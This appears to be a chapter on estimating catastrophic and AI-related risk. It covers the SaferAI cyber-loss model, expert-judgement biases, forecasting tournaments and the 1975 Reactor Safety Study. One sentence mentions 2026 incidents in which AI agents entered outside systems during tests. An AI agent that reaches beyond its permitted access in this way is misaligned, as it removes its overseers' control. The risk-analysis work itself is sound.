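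Differential privacy gives a similar guarantee for published statistics. It adds random noise so that one person's data can change the probability of any result only slightly. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results R,

P(result from D is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in R)

where ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy a person can lose. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If a health survey without a woman's data would lead an insurer to raise her premium with a probability of 20%, including her data could increase that to at most 22.1%. This holds whatever algorithm the insurer applies to the published results, including one that nobody has invented yet, and whatever else it knows about her.

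Privacy losses can add up, however. Twenty surveys like this one could have a combined ε of 2, which raises the limiting factor to 7.4. The guarantee also doesn't protect the original data if someone steals it, or prevent the insurer from learning that smokers get ill more often and charging a smoker more.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Passing a safety test, like surviving years of cryptanalysis, shows only that nobody has yet found a way to cause the failure. Better algorithms can also increase the risk from existing hardware. Gidney's estimate required no improvement in the assumed machine, and AI researchers likewise find ways to get the same performance from less computing power.

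A cipher stays the same while people attack it. DES was the same in 1993, when Wiener studied it, as in 1977, so each failed attack added to the evidence about it. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and some of the evidence about the old model won't apply to the new one.

Cryptographers also know exactly which event they fear, and they can measure how close it is by how much computing it takes to recover a key. AI risk has no comparable unit, because an estimate of the computing a harmful act requires would leave out what the AI system has access to, who is using it and how well its targets can defend themselves.

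The guarantees are hard to transfer for much the same reason, since a proof requires an exact definition of the harm. Physical limits come closest to such a guarantee. Keeping a computer off all networks limits an AI agent whatever algorithm it runs, provided that nobody has left a connection open and nobody carries out the agent's instructions. But most customers want agents that can use the internet, so this protection would remove most of the product's value for them.

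## Estimating AI risk from measured capabilities

Cryptographers can measure progress in attacks by how much computing it takes to recover a key. The nearest equivalent for AI is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that shows what a system can do. An analyst can use benchmarks to measure a system's capabilities before anyone has caused harm with it, then forecast how those capabilities will grow and estimate the resulting losses.

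AI developers mostly measure capabilities without estimating the resulting risk. Under their safety policies, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that nobody can calculate how much these safeguards reduce risk, because the thresholds don't measure it. Their group, led by the research organisation SaferAI, built a risk model that uses benchmark scores to estimate annual losses from cyberattacks.

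### A baseline without AI

The SaferAI model covers nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each kind, the expected annual loss is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these four inputs assuming AI gives attackers no significant help. This baseline is a record term, and the increase due to AI is a future term.

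One scenario concerns ransomware, with which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The researchers assumed that 10 criminal groups each attack 200 small or medium-sized businesses a year, that 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Recovery accounts for about $650,000 of the damage. The ransom adds an average of $165,000, assuming that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each.

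Even this baseline is uncertain, partly because victims may hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Published figures for the mean ransom payment ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransoms in their scenario to an estimated 3,000 people who carry out such attacks. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published worldwide total of $813 million for 2024. But the check doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage.

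The researchers divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' objectives. They estimated the chance of completing each stage, given success in the previous one, and multiplied these chances to get the attack's overall chance of success. Small improvements at each stage can therefore greatly increase the overall chance. An attack with eight stages, each with a 70% chance of success, works 5.8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80%, the attack works 17% of the time, nearly three times as often.

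### From benchmark scores to losses

The researchers considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and used the hardest task a system could solve as the measure of its capability. They then asked how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

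Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited answered these questions for the small-business scenario. Each had to make about 50 estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of capability, each with a lowest and highest plausible value. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. Their judgement was necessary because nobody has data linking a benchmark score to a criminal's chance of success.

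Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken a lot of experts' time, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. They compared its answers with the human ones in the small-business scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total losses could differ by more than a factor of ten.

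Eight of the nine results therefore depend on simulated answers, which were much lower than human answers in the only direct comparison. The human answers may also be wrong, so the comparison does not prove that the simulated ones are too low. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when language models estimate the danger of systems like themselves.

The researchers combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. Arrows lead from the benchmark scores at the top to the inputs and then to the total loss. A computer draws a value for each input from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts. Each draw uses a single expert so that one person's high or low estimates stay together.

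The resulting loss distribution describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, not the range of losses that could occur in a particular year. Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation. To estimate the chance of a year with $1 billion in losses, an insurer would need a separate model of how much individual attacks vary.

### The estimated effect of AI

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability, the best benchmark performance as of October 2025 and a hypothetical system that could solve even the hardest tasks. Expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the 2025 level, and they were greater still at the higher level. The input that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The researchers call their figures illustrative and recommend against basing decisions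 on the exact numbers.

The simulated experts gave wide ranges for the small-business scenario. With AI at the 2025 level, the most likely number of criminal groups was 12, compared with 10 in the baseline, but the 90% range ran from about 4 to 58. With the other inputs at their baseline values, that range corresponds to annual losses of $38 million to $592 million. The researchers found that all four inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

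Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a state. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way the researchers turned ranges into averages. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used the formula

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

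Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 10 attackers and a range from 5 to 60, which gives a mean of 17.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10 and the expected loss falls by 43%, although nobody has given a reason to expect fewer attackers. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often narrowed ranges this way, so these two results are poor evidence that AI made the attacks less dangerous.

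The model also assumes that defences stay the same and that attackers can use an AI system's full abilities, whatever safeguards its developer has added. The researchers could have included the chance that an attacker gets around the safeguards, but they left it out because determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards.

The risk from new kinds of attack is harder to estimate. If amateurs never attack a certain type of industrial plant today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so the analyst has to make up a number. Murray and colleagues say that attacks nobody has imagined require a different approach. The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents entered outside systems during tests, do not fit the formula either, because it starts with a number of human attackers.

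### Are two benchmarks enough?

Both benchmarks test technical skill, but several of the inputs depend on other factors. The researchers linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but acknowledged that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. They also had no benchmark for deceiving people, which is central to some of the attacks.

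One critic suggested showing experts everything known about a new AI system and asking them to estimate the annual damage directly. They could then allow for effects that the formula omits. For instance, if attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and companies that lose a lot of money will spend more on defence.

The SaferAI researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of their approach. They are working to add other evidence, including tests on realistic simulated networks and incident reports. But they defended asking about each input separately. Experts had told them that narrow questions were easier to answer, and experts who estimate only the total may be imagining different scenarios without realising it. Separate estimates also show which input causes a disagreement.

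This is a good reason to ask the narrow questions, but it doesn't show that the resulting total is more accurate. If experts agree on every input and still disagree on the total, they must disagree about the formula. The researchers chose the formula, so the model's range of losses leaves out that disagreement. Asking the same experts to estimate both the inputs and the total would reveal it. The researchers would like to do this but have not had the time or money.

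### Borrowing a distribution from a similar process

An analyst can also estimate the effect of AI from the record of a similar technology. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this record a "lookalike" distribution and uses it until there is enough data on AI. His example is an imaginary business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them.

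Perrier describes two ways to adapt the borrowed distribution. One is to start with data from older machinery and add a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure. The chance that a task takes no longer than t is then

(1 − ε) × F(t) + ε × G(t)

where F(t) is the chance for an ordinary task and G(t) is the chance when an extreme failure occurs. The other way is to assume at first that AI performs like the system it replaces. The analyst adjusts the distribution as data arrive, and chooses a different type of curve if the old one no longer fits.

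In the example, picking takes an average of 10 units of time without AI. With AI it usually takes an average of 8, but there is a 2% chance of an extreme delay. AI is still faster on average unless the extreme delays average more than 108 units, since 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 108 = 10. Perrier made similar assumptions for the other two stages and simulated the whole business, with these results:

| | Average total | Chance of exceeding 30 | Average of the worst 5% |
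|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.0 | 17% | 50.5 |
| AI in the warehouse only | 10.9 | 11% | 44.8 |
| AI at all three stages | 11.8 | 5% | 63.1 |

In Perrier's simulation, bad outcomes are rarer with AI at every stage, but the worst ones are worse. Perrier built the rare, extreme failures into the simulation, so this result is not evidence about real AI systems.

Data from actual use would correct the estimates for ordinary delays faster than those for extreme ones. By the rule of three, 150 tasks without an extreme delay would lower the upper limit on its probability only to 2%. The size of such a delay would remain a guess until some had happened.

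The method also depends on finding a good lookalike. Older warehouse robots are an obvious lookalike for an AI system that picks goods, but an agent that can write software and spend money has no obvious one. Perrier also does not link losses to a measure of capability, so his method cannot predict how losses would change if a better AI model replaced the current one. The SaferAI model can be used to attempt such a prediction.

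### How undiscovered algorithms enter the estimate

In the SaferAI model, losses depend on what an AI system can do, however its developers achieved it. If a new algorithm only makes high benchmark scores arrive sooner, the analyst doesn't have to describe the algorithm. A forecast of the scores is enough:

expected loss in year t = Σ P(capability level c in year t) × loss at level c

Researchers can account for this in the Bayesian network by entering probabilities for several scores instead of a single score. Suppose annual losses would be $100 million at a low capability level, $200 million at a middle level and $600 million at a high one. If the chances of these levels next year are 10%, 60% and 30%, the expected loss is $310 million. If faster progress in algorithms changed the chances to 5%, 35% and 60%, the expected loss would rise to $435 million.

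Progress in algorithms is difficult to forecast. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over three years, an 8-month halving time would make the same computing power about 23 times as effective. The gain would be about 6-fold if halving took 14 months and nearly 150-fold if it took 5.

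Even a single average rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Experiments on small models and earlier research could together explain less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest came from algorithms whose advantage grows with the amount of computing power used. An algorithm that seems slightly better in a small experiment may therefore have a much larger advantage in a large model.

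An analyst can extrapolate capabilities directly, without separating the effects of algorithms and computing power. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch found that the best score on the index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a forecast based on the earlier trend would have been too low.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also saw progress on cyber tasks outpace its estimates. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it. The institute first estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate gives an 8-fold increase and the second a 34-fold one. Newer models then exceeded both trends. Anyone who had used either trend to forecast capability would have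 entered too low a value into a model like SaferAI's, even if that model linked capability to losses perfectly.

This method would miss the effects of some undiscovered algorithms. An algorithm that made AI better at something the benchmarks don't test, such as coordinating thousands of agents, might leave the scores unchanged. Further improvement also has no effect on the estimate once a system solves the hardest task, so the analyst then needs harder tasks and a new round of expert judgements.

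### Capability and harm

A high score means a system can do something under test conditions, but it doesn't show how often people will use that ability to cause harm or how much harm they will do. Ziosi and colleagues add that an AI system's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The same model could therefore be more or less dangerous in use than in a test.

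A randomised trial can measure part of the gap between capability and harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The concern was that models with high scores on written biology tests might help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone while attempting a series of laboratory tasks between June and August 2025.

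On the main measure, completing the core series of tasks, four people (5.2%) succeeded in the group with language models, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759). In a later analysis, the researchers pooled the individual tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

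The trial is good evidence that access to AI models with high scores on written tests had not made most beginners competent in the laboratory. But only nine people completed the series, so the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit. The pooled interval includes both a 26% reduction in success and an increase of more than 160%. If the chance of success in the SaferAI ransomware scenario had an equally wide interval, that alone would mean annual losses could be anywhere between $76 million and $268 million.

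The result also applies only to novices using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about what later models could do or how much they would help someone with training. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks for forecasting partly because nobody can run a trial of an AI system that does not exist yet.

### Checking a model of events that have not happened

Engineers can test a flood model against past floods, but the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper found no equivalent test for models of catastrophic AI risk, because such catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for enough disasters to test a model would defeat its purpose. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, damage estimates differ so much between sources that comparing a model with past losses may not show whether it is right.

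The participants discussed several partial checks. One is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes when an input changes. If the total hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. This check offers little reassurance about the SaferAI formula, which multiplies its four inputs, so halving any of them halves the total. An analyst can also check whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. A stable ranking shows that the model is consistent, though it could still be wrong.

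Analysts could also build several models with different structures and compare them. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those with better past predictions. AI risk models have no such history, so analysts would have to choose the weights by judgement. But models that give different estimates of the total risk may still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues argue that such a shared result can be useful even when the totals are unreliable. It would help a company decide what to fix first, but would not help a regulator judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

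Researchers can also test a risk model one piece at a time. They could record the uplift the experts expect before a randomised trial, then compare it with what the volunteers achieve. In the ransomware scenario, such a trial could test whether AI helps with a particular stage of an attack, but not how many more people would become criminals because AI made the work easier. Estimates of the number of criminal groups already ranged from 4 to 58.

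## Expert judgement and the category for everything else

Estimates of how many criminal groups would use AI for ransomware varied widely, even though everyone knew what they were counting. The residual category is harder to estimate because nobody knows what belongs in it. It is the analyst's allowance for risk from causes missing from the list. No incident count or benchmark covers it, so the analyst has to ask people for a number. Psychologists have tested how well people make this kind of estimate using a much simpler problem, a car that won't start.

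### The pruned fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks such as reactor accidents. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined whether people notice when large parts of a tree are missing. The tree in the study had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A last branch covered "all other problems".

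A group of 93 students saw the full tree. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned all the groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility, so people who saw a pruned tree should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for both:

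| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "All other problems" should have been | It was | Missing share that moved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The students in the first row gave the battery 43%, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore lower the estimates of both the total risk and the residual category.

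Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to the category for everything else, while students with the same tree moved 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference may be partly chance, and even the mechanics left out more than half of the missing share.

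The correct answers in the table are other people's estimates for the full tree, not records of real breakdowns, so the 7.8% that students gave to "all other problems" on the full tree may also have been too low. An analyst also can't fix a residual category by multiplying it by two or three, the size of the error here, because the error depends on how much is missing from the list. The researchers knew how much was missing because they had removed it themselves.

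### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself, and a more detailed description usually seems more probable. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Suppose an engineer gives "one of the listed causes" a support of 6 and "some other cause" a support of 2. The other causes then get 25%. If a colleague names three of them and their support rises to 4, they get 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about the machine.

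Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" got an average of 50% on the short list, but the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" got a total of 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

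People make the opposite error, overestimating probabilities, when they judge one specific outcome at a time. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors about a patient who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164% instead of 100%. When medical students judged either survival or death in hospital, the two averages added up to 99%. A survey that asks different experts about different AI catastrophes and adds up their answers could therefore overstate the total, even while a single line for "anything else" understates the remaining risk.

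*Support Theory* reports a weaker effect when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking for frequencies doesn't remove the effect, though, since it also appeared in answers to the question about the car, which asked for failures out of 100.

#### Other explanations and later tests

A rival explanation is that people start by giving every category on a list an equal share and then adjust too little. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) found evidence of this in five studies. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

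On this account, how an analyst divides the list affects the answer. With three named risks and "anything else", an equal share is 25%. If the analyst splits one of those risks, such as cyberattacks, into five kinds, there are eight categories and an equal share is 12.5%. People will then tend to give less to "anything else", although the list covers the same risks as before.

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated some related experiments with 603 Americans. The original experiments found, for instance, that people give different answers when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week and whether the hottest day will be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, and the second suggests seven. Ding and Feldman mostly confirmed the earlier results, but with weaker effects. They found no consistent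 effect when people chose between bets instead of stating a probability.

Naming examples can also lower an estimate. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that typical examples made no difference and unusual ones lowered the estimate, which the original form of support theory can't explain. Students, for example, thought death from "a natural cause" more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". An analyst who illustrates the category for everything else with far-fetched disasters may get a lower estimate than one who gives no examples.

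#### A residual category in practice

People who plan searches for lost hikers and hunters assign a probability to each part of the search area and another to a residual category, the "rest of the world". According to Hill's *Cognition in the woods* (2012), the most common reason searchers fail to find someone in reasonable time is that the person had left the search area and the planners extended the search too late.

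Hill gave 32 men with training in search planning a map and a story about a missing deer hunter. Half of them then considered five ways the hunter could have left the search area, and their average estimate of the probability that he was outside it, called the "rest of the world", rose from 19% to 22%. The others considered five parts of the search area, and their average estimate for the rest of the world fell from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 men raised their estimate for the possibility they had examined in detail. Prompting people to think about what is missing may therefore help only a little.

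Planners revise their estimates when a search fails, but a low starting figure delays the correction. Suppose each search of the whole area has a 50% chance of finding someone who is there. If the planners start with 17% for the rest of the world, it becomes the more likely place after three failed searches. If they start with 2%, it takes six. If they start with zero, the figure never rises.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

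Discussion might correct some of these errors. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Clancy used for his model of scientific progress. The 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

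Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts how experts and superforecasters failed to agree, despite hopes that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to a consensus. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This approach is sensible because nobody can settle the disagreement by argument, but it postpones the answer.

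#### How the early questions turned out

The tournament also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

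| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice as high as the superforecasters'. In all these cases, including those on AI, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters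 did. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. This affects the future term directly, because a technology that arrives sooner has longer to cause harm. If the payment network's agents came into wide use at a rate of 0.2 a year instead of 0.1, the expected years of use over the decade would rise from 3.7 to 5.7, and the future term from 0.11 shutdowns to 0.17. But faster progress is weaker evidence of how dangerous each year of use would be, and it could also bring better defences sooner.

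### Why short-term accuracy may not carry over

Giving more weight to people whose short-term forecasts were accurate would have made little difference to the tournament's estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to trust.

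Short-term questions mostly reward people for expecting things to continue. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. A catastrophe breaks the trend, so someone could do well on these questions without any particular skill at foreseeing one.

Experts also get very little feedback on their estimates of rare events, whereas weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether it rained. Suppose one person puts the chance of a certain catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. A year without the catastrophe is consistent with both estimates. Even a century without it would favour the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1, because the chance of such a century is 37% on the first estimate and 90% on the second.

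Experts can be badly overconfident even about physical quantities in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment's clay foundation would fail. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. In other experiments, ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time. A risk estimate based on experts' stated ranges will probably understate the uncertainty too.

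### Combining judgements

If experts disagree, an analyst has to decide how to turn their answers into one number. Suppose five experts put the chance of a $1 billion loss at 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 5% and 30%. These are three reasonable ways to combine them:

| Method | Combined chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3% | $73 million |
| Median | 1% | $10 million |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together) | 1.4% | $14 million |

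The median is a good choice if the extreme answers are probably mistakes. On the tournament's short-term questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But the median would stay at 1% even if the highest answer were 90% instead of 30%, so using it discards anything that only the fifth expert knows. If the analyst thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean gives the correct chance of the loss.

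#### Multiplying uncertain steps

A single analyst's estimate can have the same problem. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and the analyst thinks that the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each step then has an average chance of 50%. If the steps and the analyst's errors about them are independent, there are 16 equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a 90% chance | Number of combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
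|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.29% |
| 4 | 1 | 65.61% |

The median chance is 0.81%, and the mean is 6.25%, nearly eight times as high. The worst combination alone accounts for about two thirds of the mean. This is why adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's estimates lowered the median risk so much without changing the mean.

An insurer that based its premiums on the median would charge too little to stay solvent, even though the true chance is more likely to be below 1% than above it. If it covered 16 separate risks of this kind, each with a possible loss of $1 billion, it would collect about $130 million in premiums but should expect one catastrophe, costing $1 billion.

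The mean is the right number for that decision, but it depends more on how the four chances are related. If they are all high or all low together, the mean rises from 6.25% to about 33%.

### The dispute over using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They say a credible probability needs either a suitable set of past cases or a well-tested theory. Astronomers have both for asteroid impacts, since they can count craters and calculate orbits. Forecasters have neither for human extinction caused by AI, so their numbers express personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can demonstrate skill at forecasting events this rare, and that stating a number can make a guess look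 like a measurement.

They also argue that a government should not restrict what people do on the basis of a contested guess, because it needs reasons its citizens can accept. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

As with Kay's objection to made-up probabilities, the usual reply is that leaving the number out treats the risk as zero. The objection matters less when a decision needs only a rough idea of the risk. Suppose a regulator is considering a $10 million safeguard that would halve the chance of a $10 billion loss. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.2%. If an expert puts that chance at 3% and a superforecaster puts it at 0.4%, the regulator should buy the safeguard either way and doesn't have to decide who is right.

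If the safeguard costs $100 million, it is worth the money only if the chance is above 2%, and the two would disagree about whether it is. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism matters most here, because the decision depends on a number that nobody can check, and averaging the answers would only hide the disagreement. But a regulator who rejects the safeguard because of its cost is also judging that the chance is below 2%, with no better evidence.

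## Nuclear reactors: a calculated risk compared with the later record

Nobody could check the first estimates of reactor risk either, because engineers made them before any commercial reactor had had a serious accident. Power reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and several have had core meltdowns, so we can now compare the estimates with the accident record.

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for the US Congress that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

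### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

In 1972 the commission appointed Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a calculation of the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the project, published his team's results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number.

Commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record could only show that the meltdown rate was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. To support a much lower figure, the team had to calculate the rate from the failures of individual parts.

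Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because its radioactive material is still decaying. Without cooling, the fuel can melt. The team concluded that only a melted core could release large amounts of radioactivity, so it needed to find the ways a core could melt.

It used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an event such as a burst pipe and follows its consequences, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree, like the one for the car that won't start, works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees.

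Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and each of two emergency pumps fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and a burst pipe melts the core once in 10 million reactor-years. But if both pumps also depend on one power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the core melts 11 times as often. The power failure is then a common cause, a single event that disables several parts. Rasmussen's team considered common causes the most uncertain part of its work.

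The team also lacked data on how often parts failed in reactors, so it borrowed failure rates from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants and raised them for parts exposed to radiation or very hot steam. The uncertainty range for most of these rates spanned a factor of 10 or 100.

The team added up all the paths to a core melt and estimated one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The team said its probabilities could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction, which puts the rate between one melt per 4,000 reactor-years and one per 100,000.

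It then combined possible releases with weather records and census data. It estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant, and that the worst case, with 3,300 deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. The experts of 1957 had guessed that an accident with a similar death toll was 1,000 times as likely.

The Reactor Safety Study did not multiply its per-reactor risk estimate by the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because that would assume future reactors were the same as current ones. The study team expected them to be safer, as newer cars and aircraft had been, and advised against using its results beyond 100 reactors and about five years. This implied a downward adjustment for future technology, but the team did not estimate its size. The team also left sabotage out of the total because it had no convincing way to estimate the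 probability.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the event trees and fault trees but not of how the team had used them. They could not tell whether the estimated rate of core melts was too high or too low. They were certain that it was uncertain by more than a factor of 5, but could not say how much more.

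One of their examples was the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single failures involve all the rods, all three fail once in a million attempts. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

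They preferred a later calculation by NRC staff, who knew of a reactor in Germany whose shutdown system had turned out not to work during a test. One such fault in 659 reactor-years, lasting an average of two weeks before a monthly test reveals it, gives a probability of

1/659 × 2/52 = 0.00006

that the system will be broken when it is needed. This was four to five times the study's estimate.

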